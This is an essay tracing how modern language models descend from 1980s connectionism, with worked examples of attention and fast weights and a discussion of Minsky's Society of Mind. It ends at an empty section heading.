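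*A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio et al., 2003) moved to real text. The standard models of the time counted how often short sequences of words occurred, so they worked poorly on sequences that were missing from their training text. Bengio's network instead learned a vector, or list of numbers, for each word in a vocabulary of thousands. It passed the vectors of the preceding few words through a hidden layer and output a probability for every word in the vocabulary. If "cat" and "dog" have similar vectors, training on a sentence about a cat walking in a bedroom also makes a similar sentence about a dog more probable. The network predicted better than the best counting models on two collections of text, one of about a million words and the other of about 15 million. Unlike Elman's network, it used a fixed window of words instead of a running memory.

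In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google left out the hidden layer, which reduced computation enough to train on billions of words. Some relations between words appeared as directions among the vectors. For example, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the one for "queen". Other programs could reuse the vectors, but each word had only one, so "bank" had the same vector whether it meant a riverside or a business, a problem Hinton had pointed out in 1986.

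Transformers solved much of this with a mechanism called attention, which makes the vector for "bank" change with the sentence. OpenAI and other companies then trained large transformers on much of the public internet and found that the same network could translate, answer questions and write programs. They now train the models further, for example to follow instructions. Knott teaches newcomers much the same history in *How do ‘Large Language Models’ work?*, from back-propagation through Elman and word vectors to GPT-2, the transformer that OpenAI released in 2019. At each step, the network learns its representations from prediction errors.

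### Teachers, students and grants

The two periods also have people in common. Hinton took a degree in experimental psychology at Cambridge before his doctorate in AI, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2024). After Cambridge, he worked on a project that recorded young children at home to test Noam Chomsky's theory that grammar is innate, which Hinton thought was rubbish. When he arrived in Edinburgh in 1972, he planned to build a system called LUDWIG, short for "Language Understanding Device Without Innate Grammar". His supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, had recently given up neural networks for symbolic AI and kept trying to persuade him to do the same. Hinton repeatedly promised to switch if he couldn't make networks work within another six months.

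As a professor in Toronto, Hinton supervised several of the people who later made neural networks work. In 2009 his students George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed showed that a neural network could slightly outperform the existing technology at one stage of speech recognition. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever built the image network of 2012. Sutskever then helped develop networks that turn one sequence of words into another, which became important for machine translation, and he co-founded OpenAI. Hinton's students have founded several such companies (KUAR, *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed*, 2026).

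Rumelhart's student Michael Jordan is another link between the two fields. He wrote the chapter on linear algebra in the first of the volumes edited by Rumelhart and McClelland, and became a leading figure in machine learning. As a young researcher, Bengio worked with him. McClelland also took part in both fields. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) published *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* at the conference now called NeurIPS, one of the main meetings in machine learning. They trained Elman's network on strings of symbols from a small artificial grammar, and it learned to recognise the grammatical strings perfectly.

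Much of the early money was for research on the mind. In the late 1970s the National Science Foundation gave Rumelhart and McClelland separate grants to study how a word affects the perception of its letters, according to the Golden Goose Award. The psychologist Don Norman got money from the private Sloan Foundation to bring together young scientists from several fields, which brought Hinton to San Diego. The Office of Naval Research and the System Development Foundation paid for the work on back-propagation. McClelland, who received his share of the award in 2024, told Stanford Report that he had not expected any of this to lead to modern AI and "was never thinking about building an AI" (*The cognitive research behind AI's rise*, 2024).

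These ties show how the ideas spread and that psychology funded some of them. They are weaker evidence about the ideas themselves, because students often keep using their teachers' tools after abandoning their theories.

### What McClelland and Hinton claim

In 2014, when networks had begun to do well at recognising speech and images, Rogers and McClelland reviewed the technical advances that might explain this success and found an early version of each in the 1980s or very soon after. For example, image networks apply the same small feature detector at every position in a picture, so that they don't have to learn a separate one for each place. The back-propagation chapter of the 1986 volumes had already introduced this technique. They suggested that the most important developments since then might be very large training sets and the computers to process them. A young child sees millions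 of images and hears millions of words a year, and perhaps networks had only needed experience closer to that scale and the computing power to learn from it.

They offered this as one possible view and said there was considerable uncertainty about the causes. They also wrote three years before the transformer, so their list could not include it. Later developments support their point about scale, because companies have made the same kinds of network far more capable by using more data and computing power. But the first version of an idea does not always work, and if many researchers took twenty years to find the right details, those details were part of the advance.

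*Geoffrey Hinton's 2024 Nobel Prize Lecture* is mostly about Boltzmann machines, networks of noisy units that settle into probable combinations of states. Hinton, who shared the physics prize with Hopfield, had given up editing the PDP volumes to work on them. He and Terrence Sejnowski found a simple learning rule for these machines in 1983, but large networks took far too long to settle. Seventeen years later, Hinton removed the connections between hidden units, which made learning much faster. Researchers could then train a stack of such networks one layer at a time and use the result as the starting point for back-propagation.

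Between 2006 and 2011 several laboratories trained deep networks in this way. Their work persuaded people that such networks could work, and others then found simpler ways to set the starting weights. Hinton calls Boltzmann machines "historical enzymes", because they made a change possible and were not needed afterwards. Training layer by layer was also on Rogers and McClelland's list of advances with roots in the 1980s, so at least one item on that list turned out to be a temporary aid. The philosopher Peter Ludlow, in 3:16 AM's *About that Nobel Prize in Physics…*, objects that the Nobel organisation encouraged people to credit the prize-winning work with applications it never had. His objection is fair if the work is Boltzmann machines and the application is language models. The family tree network is a much better candidate for an ancestor of language models, although Hinton did not mention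 it in the lecture.

He has done so often elsewhere. At a conference in Las Vegas, R&D World reported, he called it his "little language model" and used it to rebut the idea that language models store text and paste pieces of it together. The network stored no sentences, yet it could complete ones it had not seen. This shows that a network trained by prediction can do more than copy, though whether a large model also copies depends on the model and the text.

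McClelland emphasises emergence, the idea that many simple elements can together produce behaviour that none of them shows alone. Rogers and McClelland compare it to a honeycomb. The hexagons result from bees packed side by side and pushing wax against each other, though the cells are so regular that the bees might seem to follow a design. Grammar may likewise look like a set of rules, although the network that produces it contains none. In *The Emergent Mind* (2025), Gaurav Suri and McClelland argue that intelligence in both people and machines arises from interactions among simple units.

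### Does a shared method mean a shared theory?

Using back-propagation does not require any view about how people think. A meteorologist, for example, can use it to train a network to forecast rain. Rogers and McClelland themselves say that current machine learning builds on PDP ideas but is less concerned with the details of human cognition. If deep learning shared only back-propagation with the PDP programme, it would be an application of the programme's best tool rather than a continuation of the programme.

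Most of the seven PDP tenets that Rogers and McClelland list also describe a language model. Its knowledge is in its weights, learning changes those weights, and each word is represented as a pattern over many units that also take part in other patterns. What the model learns depends on the statistics of its text. The tenet that fits worst is that processing runs in both directions. When a language model predicts the next word, signals pass through its layers in one direction, whereas in McClelland and Rumelhart's reading model they run both ways. But the family tree network also ran in one direction, so this departure began inside the PDP group.

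Connectionism and deep learning also share a claim that could have turned out to be false, that a machine can learn language without being given word meanings or a grammar. In 1983 the journalist Robert Wright interviewed Hinton for an article on AI. In *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, Wright (2026) recalls assuming, like most people in the field, that somebody would have to build the meanings of words into a machine. Language models start without a dictionary or a grammar and learn to use words from text. In a 2018 lecture, Hinton said that such a system has plenty of linguistic knowledge but "it wasn't put in by people". He had wanted this from LUDWIG, and Elman's network had suggested it might be possible. The evidence that machines can learn language this way is now overwhelming. Wright doubts that even Hinton saw the whole picture in 1983. He is probably right, because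 Hinton could have wanted a machine to learn language without innate grammar and still not foreseen that next-word prediction on a huge scale would do it.

The evidence about people is much weaker. The abstract of Hinton's 2025 lecture calls large language models "by far the best model we have of how people understand language". McClelland is more cautious and points out that people learn from far less data than networks trained with back-propagation. Elman had warned, when discussing his letter network, that prediction is not a language learner's main goal. Language models show that a system can acquire grammar and word meanings by predicting text, which removes one reason for thinking that this knowledge must be innate. To show that children learn in the same way, researchers would have to compare children with models in detail, including how much experience each needs and what mistakes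 each makes while learning.

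## The case that the descent is partial or misdescribed

Scientists have compared deep networks with people and other animals in detail since about 2010, when graphics processors made large networks practical for ordinary laboratories. In *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism* (2025), the cognitive scientists Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin argue that these comparisons serve a different purpose from the PDP group's models. They divide connectionism at around 2010 into a classical and a modern tendency, with different goals, mechanisms and questions. They consider only networks used as models of the brain or behaviour, not engineering uses. If they are right, there is a break with the PDP work of 1986 even within cognitive science, where one would expect the continuity to be strongest.

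### Explanation and prediction

Classical connectionists built models to find out what their theories implied. Guest and Martin quote McClelland, who in 2009 called models "tools for exploring the implications of ideas" and warned that a good fit never shows that a model is the true explanation. He and Rumelhart had built their reading model to explore ideas in this way.

Guest and Martin quote two neuroscientists to illustrate the modern tendency. Josh McDermott describes the goal of the science as predicting what systems will do. Jonas Kubilius counts a phenomenon as understood, first and foremost, when a model predicts all the variation in the data that is not noise. By that standard, the best network is the one that predicts most accurately, even if nobody can say which of its properties matter.

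An earlier paper, Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, sets out the reasoning that they find in the modern literature:

1. If a model correlates with human behaviour or brain activity, it does what humans do.
2. This model correlates with human behaviour or brain activity.
3. Therefore it does what humans do.

The conclusion follows if the first premise is true. But that premise implies that a model which does not do what humans do cannot correlate with human data. Image networks are a counterexample. Their answers on ordinary photographs agree well with people's, yet a change to the pixels that no person can see may cause a network to label a panda as a gibbon. Researchers who find these failures usually say that the network needs different training or an extra mechanism. They do not conclude that it never correlated with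 human data.

Guest and Martin infer that nobody believes the premise that if a model correlates with human data, it does what humans do. It is more sensible to assume the reverse, that if a model does what humans do, it will correlate with human data. A correlation then proves nothing about the mechanism, because very different systems can give the same answers. For example, a written list of the four cases of exclusive-or gives the same outputs as a network with a hidden unit, but the list has no units.

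Scientists can reply that a good fit is evidence of a shared mechanism, even if it does not prove one. The strength of that evidence depends on how well other mechanisms would have fitted the data. Suppose a network that works like the brain would fit some data with probability 0.9. If a network that works differently would fit them with probability 0.8, a good fit multiplies the odds of a shared mechanism by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. If the probability for the different network is 0.1, the odds rise ninefold. So the warning applies most to large, flexible networks that could have fitted almost anything, and least to a model that predicts an unusual pattern of errors in advance.

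The 2010 date is harder to defend than the distinction. One of Guest and Martin's own examples of the faulty reasoning comes from 2004, when Rogers, McClelland and colleagues took their model's match with human performance to suggest that its representations "may provide a good analog" to human ones. The classical aims also persisted after 2010. *An Introduction to Connectionist Theories of Semantic Cognition* (Karoui, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) is based on lectures in which McClelland still starts from the premise that concepts are patterns of activity. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) argues for pursuing both goals. It proposes that researchers can now build models that solve the real problems of natural cognition and then work out how the solutions function, though the second step is still mostly a plan.

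Guest and Martin's argument is therefore stronger as a description of two coexisting tendencies than of two periods. They also point out that, unlike in 1986, private industry now pays for much of the research and many models have secret code and training data. Anyone could read all 104 facts in Hinton's family trees, but outside scientists mostly cannot find out what a commercial language model learned from, which makes it hard to use one to test a theory of learning.

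### Earlier inventors

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber agrees that deep learning has old roots, but thinks people trace it to the wrong work. *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (Schmidhuber, 2022) dates its start to 1965, when Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa were working in Soviet Ukraine. They grew a network one layer at a time, fitted each layer by regression, then used separate data to remove units that did not help. By 1971 Ivakhnenko had described a network with eight layers. According to Schmidhuber, these networks also learned distributed internal representations, twenty years before the family tree network.

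In 1967 Shun-Ichi Amari in Japan proposed training all the layers of a network together by gradient descent, changing every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. He and his student Saito applied it to a five-layer network with two trainable layers, and the network learned to separate classes that no straight line could separate. This was two years before *Perceptrons*, so the usual claim that nobody then knew how to train hidden units needs qualifying. In 1972 Amari published a network that learns to recall patterns by settling into a stable state. Schmidhuber regards the Hopfield network of 1982 as the same network with an added analysis of how much it can store.

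In 1979, Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan built a deep network for images that applied copies of the same detector at every position. This was seven years before the 1986 back-propagation chapter to which Rogers and McClelland trace the technique. In 1969, Fukushima had also used units that pass on a positive input unchanged and otherwise output zero. Such units later helped make very deep networks trainable. The slope of the smooth curve that Rumelhart and colleagues used is never more than 0.25, so across ten layers the slopes alone can shrink an error signal about a millionfold. An active unit of Fukushima's kind has a slope of 1, which does not shrink the signal.

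Back-propagation has several inventors. Schmidhuber gives priority to Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student who described the efficient backward calculation in 1970. His *Who invented backpropagation?* (2014) finds related methods in the work of control engineers such as Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson in the early 1960s. Liu's *backstory of backpropagation* shows how close the connection is with the example of a car on a highway. The driver chooses how hard to press the pedal at each moment to minimize the total cost in fuel, comfort and time. To improve the plan, an engineer works backwards from the end of the journey, calculating how much the final cost depends on the car's position and speed at each earlier moment. Back-propagation is the same calculation with layers in place of moments and weights in place of pedal pressure.

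Schmidhuber credits his own team with the foundations of the most cited networks, though he acknowledges the apparent conflict of interest and says that later historians may correct him. Some of the ancestors he names for deep learning are very remote. He calls the method of least squares, which Adrien-Marie Legendre published in 1805, a linear neural network. The equations are the same, but Legendre was fitting observations and had no theory of thought to pass on.

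Hinton conceded the main point when Schmidhuber attacked his Honda Prize. He replied, "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation", and credited Rumelhart (Synced, 2020). Liu's distinction between priority and paternity helps separate the claims to the method. Linnainmaa has priority without paternity, because neural network researchers did not learn the method from him, either from his thesis, which was in Finnish, or from his English paper of 1976. Paul Werbos has both, because he worked out the method in 1971 and influenced other researchers after struggling to publish it until about 1982. Rumelhart rediscovered it in 1982, and after the 1986 paper nobody needed to discover it again. He has only paternity, which is what a claim of descent requires.

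Fukushima's case is different, because later image networks did build on his design. He based its arrangement on studies of the visual cortex, so although deep learning inherited much from the PDP group, these networks also have a source outside it. Long short-term memory, a network with a protected store for earlier information, also came from outside the group. Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published it in 1997, and Sutskever's translation network of 2014 used it.

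### How the story came to be told

In the familiar history, Minsky and Papert stopped research on neural networks in 1969 and the PDP group revived it in 1986. An essay in Triple Ampersand (2020) takes two terms from work by Trevor Pinch and Olazaran to describe how such stories form. In the "official-history mode", people treat the mathematics as having settled the dispute, while in the "research-area mode", specialists continue to disagree about what it means. Olazaran found that the specialists had a lot of room for interpretation, which helps explain why the official version could change so completely in the late 1980s.

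Papert told the familiar history as a fairy tale in which he and Minsky are the huntsmen sent to kill Snow White. The princess is the neural network, and her jealous sister is symbolic AI, who wants all the US Defense Department's research money for herself. But the huntsmen bring back a pig's heart, because their book, *Perceptrons*, had proved limits only for networks with one trainable layer. Papert was also mocking the PDP volumes, which he thought slipped into a fairy-tale tone when they described "Minsky and Papert's day" as a distant age before the important discoveries. He was defending his own book, but Ivakhnenko and Amari had already made some of those discoveries by then, which supports him on this point.

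In *Neurons spike back*, a social history of the field, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) argue that calling deep learning "artificial intelligence" oversimplifies its history, because the symbolic researchers who dominated AI had long mocked and excluded the people working on neural networks. They trace the spirit of deep learning to cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines that flourished in the 1940s and 1950s. Plentiful data and computing power later made it possible to revive the cybernetic idea of machines that adapt to their surroundings. Schmidhuber also puts today's networks closer to cybernetics than to what researchers called AI after 1956.

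Guest and Martin cite the historian Margaret Boden, who dates the conception of connectionism to the 1740s, when David Hartley tried to ground thinking in associations in the brain. Papert described connectionism as "behaviorism in computer's clothing", because a network learns from inputs, responses and feedback, without needing innate dispositions. The philosopher Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, views this ancestry more favourably. He finds that learning from evaluative feedback underlies systems as different as language models and game-playing programs, as associationists would have hoped. He argues that this supports a modest associationism, modest partly because the systems also depend on architectures that associationists did not envisage.

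In these longer histories, 1986 is one stage in the descent rather than its beginning. It still matters because the PDP group had working models, while Hartley had no way to test his associations. The transformer is a more serious challenge to the claim of descent, because its architecture does not appear in the PDP volumes.

### How attention works

A transformer turns each piece of text, usually a word or part of a word, into a vector. At each layer, learned weights convert the vector at every position into three new ones: a query, a key and a value. To update one position, the network compares its query q with the key k of each position that it may draw on. It multiplies the matching entries, adds up the products and divides by the square root of the number of entries d:

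score = (q · k) / √d

The network then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses these to combine the values:

weightᵢ = e^(scoreᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(scoreⱼ)

output = Σᵢ weightᵢ × valueᵢ

Take the phrase "the river bank", and suppose that the query for "bank" is (2, 1, 0, 0). If the key for "river" is (2, 0, 0, 1), the products add up to 4, and dividing by √4 gives a score of 2. If the key for "the" is (0, 0, 3, 0), its score is 0. Leaving out "bank" itself, the weights are:

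- river: e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39 ≈ 0.88
- the: e⁰ / (e² + e⁰) = 1 / 8.39 ≈ 0.12

With the value (1, 0) for "river" and (0, 1) for "the", the output is (0.88, 0.12). The network adds this output to the vector for "bank", so that vector now contains information about rivers. The phrase "savings bank" would give a different result. A real transformer does several such calculations in parallel in each layer, with different learned weights, and then sends each position's vector through an ordinary hidden layer.

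In the PDP formula for net input, a connection's weight changes only through learning. Here the weights of 0.88 and 0.12 depend on the activations and change with every text, and training determines only how the network calculates them.

### The seven tenets and the transformer

| PDP tenet | In a transformer that generates text |
|---|---|
| Activation spreads through weighted connections | Kept, but attention calculates some of the weights anew for each text |
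| Thoughts and perceptions are patterns over many units | Kept |
| Processing runs in both directions | Largely dropped |
| Knowledge is in the weights, with no separate store | Kept for what it learned in training; the current text has a temporary store |
| Learning changes the weights and leaves no copy of the experience | True of training, but not of learning from examples in the prompt |
| Processing, learning and representation are graded and variable | Graded throughout; most of the variability comes from choosing words at random |
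| Learning depends on the statistics of the environment | Kept |

Distributed patterns have survived best, as vectors that may have thousands of entries. A mixture of experts uses a learned router to send each input to a few of many subnetworks, but the patterns within each subnetwork are still distributed.

Many PDP models had noisy units, whereas a transformer calculates practically the same probabilities every time it receives the same text. The variability in its output comes mainly from the program around it, which picks the next word at random according to those probabilities.

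The biggest loss is settling, the main mechanism in McClelland and Rumelhart's 1981 reading model. A transformer instead runs through a fixed number of layers. In a model that generates text, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so in "I saw the bank from my canoe" the vector for "bank" can't reflect the word "canoe". The network can still combine the two words at the position for "canoe", which can draw on "bank". Other transformers let each position draw on the words to either side, but signals still move only upwards through the layers.

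Some of the old behaviour may survive in another form. In 2020 Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed that attention has the same mathematical form as one update of a modern version of Hopfield's network. A stack of layers could then resemble several steps of settling, although each layer has its own weights and nothing makes the network continue until it is stable. Each word that a language model produces also becomes part of its next input, so a model that writes out its reasoning can correct an earlier step. But the units inside it do not excite and inhibit each other as the units in the 1981 model did.

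The temporary store conflicts with the tenets more directly. While a transformer produces text, the program keeps the keys and values from all earlier positions, and each new query selects among them. Elman's network, which Rogers and McClelland include among PDP models, also had a store, but that store held only the previous step. Anything from further back had to survive being mixed with new input at every step. A transformer's store grows with the text, so a name from the first sentence remains as accessible as one from the last. For 1,000 positions, each attention calculation makes about 500,000 comparisons between queries and keys.

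A transformer's keys and values are patterns of activation that disappear when the conversation ends. Rogers and McClelland also count the contents of working memory as patterns of activation, and their tenet against stored copies concerns long-term memory, so the transformer does not technically violate it. It is still a poor model of human working memory, because nobody can hold thousands of words exactly and consult any of them at will.

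### Learning from examples in the prompt

A language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, the text that a user gives it. Suppose a prompt contains several film reviews, each labelled "foo" if it is favourable and "bar" if it is not. Given one more review, the model will usually supply the right label, although nobody trained it to use the words this way and its weights do not change. In 2020 Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI tested this ability systematically with GPT-3. The model got about 34 percent of three-digit additions right with no examples in the prompt, and about 80 percent with dozens.

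Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described part of the mechanism in 2022. Suppose that a text mentions an invented person called Vorn Tazik, and later the word "Vorn" comes up again. Two attention calculations in different layers can then predict "Tazik":

1. In an earlier layer, each position takes in information about the word before it. The position for "Tazik" now contains the information that "Vorn" came before it.
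2. In a later layer, the second "Vorn" produces a query that matches this information. Most of the attention weight goes to "Tazik", and the network copies that word into its prediction.

Olsson and colleagues found that this mechanism develops during training at about the same time as the model becomes sharply better at learning from the prompt. The mechanism explains how a model can repeat a sequence it has seen once. It may also explain more abstract cases, such as the film reviews, but this is less certain.

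It is also not always clear that the model has learned anything new from the examples in its prompt. In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues gave models examples with random labels, and on many classification tasks the scores barely fell. The examples must have worked mainly by indicating which familiar task to do. A year later Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google reversed the labels, so that favourable reviews were labelled negative. Small models mostly ignored the reversal, but large ones followed it, and they could only have learned to do so from the prompt.

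Learning from a prompt is the clearest departure from the PDP account, in which learning means changing the weights. A model acquires this ability through weight changes during training, but what it learns from a particular prompt exists only in its activations.

### Multiplicative connections and fast weights

The PDP group had already considered connections whose effect depends on other activations. The 1986 volumes describe units that add up products of activations:

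netᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼₖ aⱼ aₖ

If aₖ is 0, unit j has no effect on unit i through this connection, so unit k acts as a switch. Hinton had used multiplicative connections in 1981 in a network for recognising objects in different orientations. In a chapter on reading, McClelland described a central store of knowledge that could set up connections in other networks while they were working. In 1987 Hinton and David Plaut gave every connection two weights, a slow-changing one for lasting knowledge and a fast-changing one that soon faded.

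Fast weights are mathematically close to attention. In the 1986 example of the rose and the steak, the network stored each pair by adding products of sight and smell activations to its weights. Call each sight pattern a key kᵢ and each smell pattern a value vᵢ. When the network receives a new sight pattern q, its output is:

output = ¼ Σᵢ (kᵢ · q) vᵢ

Apart from the scaling, this is attention without the exponential step. The sight of the rose gives the rose's smell a weight of 1, and the steak's smell a weight of 0 if the two sights are uncorrelated. If a network changes temporary weights in this way while it reads a prompt, it is still learning by changing weights, and the PDP tenet needs only a small amendment.

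An ordinary transformer does not quite fit this reading. The exponential step exaggerates differences between scores. In the earlier example, raising the larger score from 2 to 4 would raise its weight from 0.88 to 0.98. This makes retrieval more selective, but no fixed number of temporary weights can reproduce it exactly, so the transformer has to keep each key and value separately. The 1986 example always has 16 connections, which can hold at most four pairs without confusion because four sight units allow only four mutually uncorrelated patterns.

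Schmidhuber published a network in 1991 that learned to produce fast weights for another network, and he now describes it as a transformer with a linear form of attention. The Substack writer akmaier, in *Five Months in Munich*, points out that the term "linear attention" became popular much later, although Schmidhuber was already writing about internal spotlights of attention in 1993. By akmaier's account, the Google researchers' contribution in 2017 was to combine attention, information about word order, a training recipe and calculations that suit modern chips in a way that worked on real text. The attention they used came more directly from machine translation, where Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had introduced it in 2014 so that a network could draw on every word of the original sentence instead of compressing it into one vector. Liu distinguishes priority from paternity,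 and the case that the fast weights of the 1980s came before attention is much stronger than the case that attention descends from them.

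## Minsky's alternative: a society of specialised agencies

PDP networks and transformers each use one kind of mechanism for everything they learn. Marvin Minsky thought no single mechanism could account for a mind, and he came to this view partly by building a robot. In the late 1960s he, Papert and their students connected a computer to a camera and a mechanical hand and programmed it to copy structures made of children's blocks. Singh (2003), in *Examining the Society of Mind*, recounts that no method worked well by itself. The robot could rarely make out a block's shape from the camera image alone, so it also needed knowledge about which objects were likely to be there. The whole system needed hundreds of small programs. In the 1970s Minsky and Papert began a book about minds made of many such processes, but they gave up because the ideas were not ready, and Minsky later finished one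 on his own.

### A child builds a tower

In *The Society of Mind*, Minsky (1986) calls the simplest parts of a mind agents. An agent is about as complex as a small piece of a computer program and works mainly by switching other agents on or off. An agency is a group of agents that together do a job none could do alone.

*The World of Blocks*, an early section of the book, applies this to a child building a tower. An agent called Builder is in control and works through three others:

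- Begin chooses a place for the tower.
- Add puts another block on top. It uses Find, which relies on See; Get, which relies on Move and Grasp; and Put, which relies on Move and Release.
- End decides whether the tower is high enough.

Each of these jobs is harder than it sounds. See has to pick out blocks that are partly hidden, and Find must not choose a block that is holding up the tower. Whenever an agent needs a complicated ability, Minsky replaces it with a group of simpler agents. Otherwise his explanation of intelligence would depend on a part that is itself intelligent. Builder knows how to build towers when viewed from outside, as an agency, even though inside it is only a few switches that contain no knowledge.

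Builder needs no information about how Grasp shapes the fingers. In *ONR Final Report 1988*, on his work for the US Office of Naval Research, Minsky (1988) gives a general reason. Specialised agencies develop their own internal codes, so they cannot interpret each other's internal workings. They can only use each other for their effects, which Minsky calls exploitation. Other agencies have to act as managers and decide which agencies get limited resources, such as the child's one free hand. The managers work from summaries that their subordinates prepare, because the full details would overwhelm them.

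Exploitation can be very indirect. MIT Media Lab's *Society of Mind* (2015), a set of course slides, gives Minsky's example of a professor who is falling asleep while trying to work. Work cannot switch off Sleep directly, but it can arouse Anger through a fantasy that a rival is about to solve the same problem, and Anger keeps the professor awake.

Conflicts between agents in the block-building child follow a rule of noncompromise. Suppose Wrecker, an agent that knocks towers down, becomes active while Builder is still at work. Both are subordinates of an agent for playing with blocks. The longer they obstruct each other, the weaker that agent becomes against its competitors, until Eat, for example, may take over and the child goes off for a snack. A PDP network would settle the conflict by weighing the evidence on each side. Minsky thought it was often better to drop both sides and turn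 to another agency, since a compromise between building and wrecking is no use to either.

### Memory, supervision and growth

When the child succeeds with a tower, the mind forms what Minsky calls a K-line (short for "knowledge-line"), an agent that attaches itself to the other agents active at the time. Switching it on later arouses them again and puts the child into a state of mind much like the earlier one. *K-Lines*, the section of the book that introduces the idea, borrows an image from Minsky's student Kenneth Haase. Someone who smears their hands with red paint before repairing a bicycle will leave red marks on every tool they use, and next time they can take out all the red tools in advance. The scheme needs refining, because a wrench that did not fit would be red as well.

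A K-line should also not restore everything. *Level-Bands* considers the sentence "Jack is flying his kite", which brings to mind string and wind although it mentions neither. Details of one particular kite from the past would get in the way. Minsky therefore attaches K-lines most firmly to agents at a middle level of detail. For the tower, the K-line would bring back Find, Get and Put but not the exact position of last week's blocks.

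Minsky's K-lines combine a distributed representation, like that of PDP memory, with a local one. The remembered state is a pattern over many agents, but a single agent stands for the whole memory. Minsky also proposed that agencies communicate over shared bundles of wires, with each signal using a small random set of them. With 100 wires and five per signal, there are about 75 million possible signals. Hinton and colleagues claimed the same efficiency for distributed codes.

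Some parts of the mind monitor other parts. *B-Brains* divides the brain into an A-brain, connected to the outside world, and a B-brain, connected only to the A-brain. If a child keeps putting a block on a slope and it keeps sliding off, the B-brain can detect the repetition and suppress the agents responsible, without any information about blocks or slopes. It can also do harm by mistaking useful repetition, such as adding a long column of numbers, for a pointless loop. Minsky suggests that people feel this interference as boredom. A C-brain could monitor the B-brain in turn, though two parts that monitor each other too closely might become unstable.

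Singh adds a second kind of supervision, which Minsky called negative expertise. A suppressor stops a bad action, such as pulling out the bottom block. A censor acts earlier and stops the line of thought that usually leads to that action. Minsky suspected that such knowledge might make up most of what people know, even though nobody sees it being used.

Minsky argued that minds grow largely by adding managers, a claim he called Papert's principle. Daily Papert's *Papert's Principle* reproduces his statement of it, which rests on experiments by the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. When someone pours water from a wide jar into a tall, thin one, most five-year-olds think there is now more water, while most seven-year-olds think the amount is the same. On Papert's explanation, the younger child goes by the height, while the older child has a new manager over the agents for height and width. These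 agents conflict, since taller suggests more and thinner suggests less, so by the rule of noncompromise their manager drops out. Another manager then decides based on what happened to the water, and the amount is judged the same because nobody added or removed any. The older child needs only a better arrangement of existing abilities, not sharper eyesight. Timing also matters, because a manager is of little use until its subordinates are competent.

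### Insulation

Minsky objected that people think of intelligence too much in terms of making connections. He argued that barriers between parts, which he called insulation, are just as important. He asked readers to imagine an animal with a mutated gene whose product, S, comes to do two vital jobs, one in the heart and one in the brain. The animal benefits at first because it does more with less. Later, almost any change to S that improves the heart will harm the brain, so neither can develop much further.

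Suppose that the heart works best when S is 2 and the brain when S is 6, and that each organ's loss is the square of the distance between S and its best value. The best compromise is 4, with a total loss of 2² + 2² = 8, and any small change makes the total worse. With two separate genes, the loss would be zero. Evolution escapes such traps because genes are sometimes duplicated, so one copy can keep doing the old job while the other changes. Minsky thought that neural networks could do the same. When learning stalls, one could duplicate the hidden units that have large weights, alter the copies, and later remove any that had not become useful in their own right.

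A weight that serves two tasks is in the same position as S. But the overlap that Minsky warned about also lets a network apply what it has learned about dogs to wolves, and sharing does no harm when both tasks need the same value. Minsky accepted this, and cautioned that too much insulation would leave a mind full of agencies that could not share what they had learned. His argument applies to tasks whose demands conflict, and it does not establish how common such tasks are.

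Insulation also reduces wiring. Connecting each of 1,000 agents to every other takes 499,500 connections. If the agents are split into ten groups of 100, connecting all the agents within each group takes 49,500, and linking one manager from each group to the other managers takes another 45. If a mind grows by adding groups of the same size, most agents never need more connections. Minsky conjectured that large systems for common sense would be organised this way, though he admitted that he had no formal theory. He drew an analogy with a result from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had proved that most logical functions need circuits whose size grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Engineers rarely run into this, because the functions they want are nearly always combinations of simpler ones. Useful knowledge may divide into simpler parts in the same way.

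### Doing several things at once

In an epilogue added to *Perceptrons* in 1988, Minsky and Papert argued that the "parallel" and "distributed" in "parallel distributed processing" are in tension, because the more distributed a system is, the fewer different things it can do at once. Two unrelated jobs need separate agencies, or their patterns will mix. If each job then splits in two, each part gets a quarter of the machinery, and after a few more splits no part has enough. Keeping everything in one network avoids this fragmentation, but the patterns then have to interact. This can help when several clues bear on one answer, but it causes trouble when a scene contains two objects of the same type, because both need the same units.

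Papert admitted that intuition is a poor guide to whether different tasks can share a network. People have good reason to put different activities in different rooms, yet radio signals share the same space and a tuner can still separate them. He wanted to settle each case mathematically, and used exclusive-or as an example. A single layer of weights can learn to answer "yes" only when the first input is on and the second off, or only in the opposite case, but it cannot learn to answer "yes" in exactly these two cases. *Perceptrons* contains much worse examples, including pairs of tasks of order 1, meaning that each detector needs to look at only one point, whose combination cannot be computed with detectors of any fixed size. Papert complained that connectionists assumed, without checking, that their networks with hidden layers avoided such problems.

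Recursion, in which a process has to use itself partway through, raises a similar difficulty. Suppose the child wants a red block but a blue one is lying on top of it. Get has to interrupt its work on the red block, use itself to move the blue one, and then return to the red one. If Get has only one place to record its target, "blue" overwrites "red" and the child forgets which block it wanted in the first place. A network that reuses the same units for both steps has this problem unless it has a separate short-term memory. Minsky said that adding one might easily fix it, for example with a stack of temporary K-lines.

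Part of this argument no longer holds for later networks. Minsky wrote in 1988 that ordinary computers avoid wasteful duplication with "virtual copies", which share one program but keep separate data, and that nobody knew much about how to do this in a network. A transformer does something similar by applying the same weights at every position in a text while keeping a separate vector for each position. It can therefore apply the same knowledge to two objects in a sentence while keeping their activations separate.

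### Sums that hide their parts

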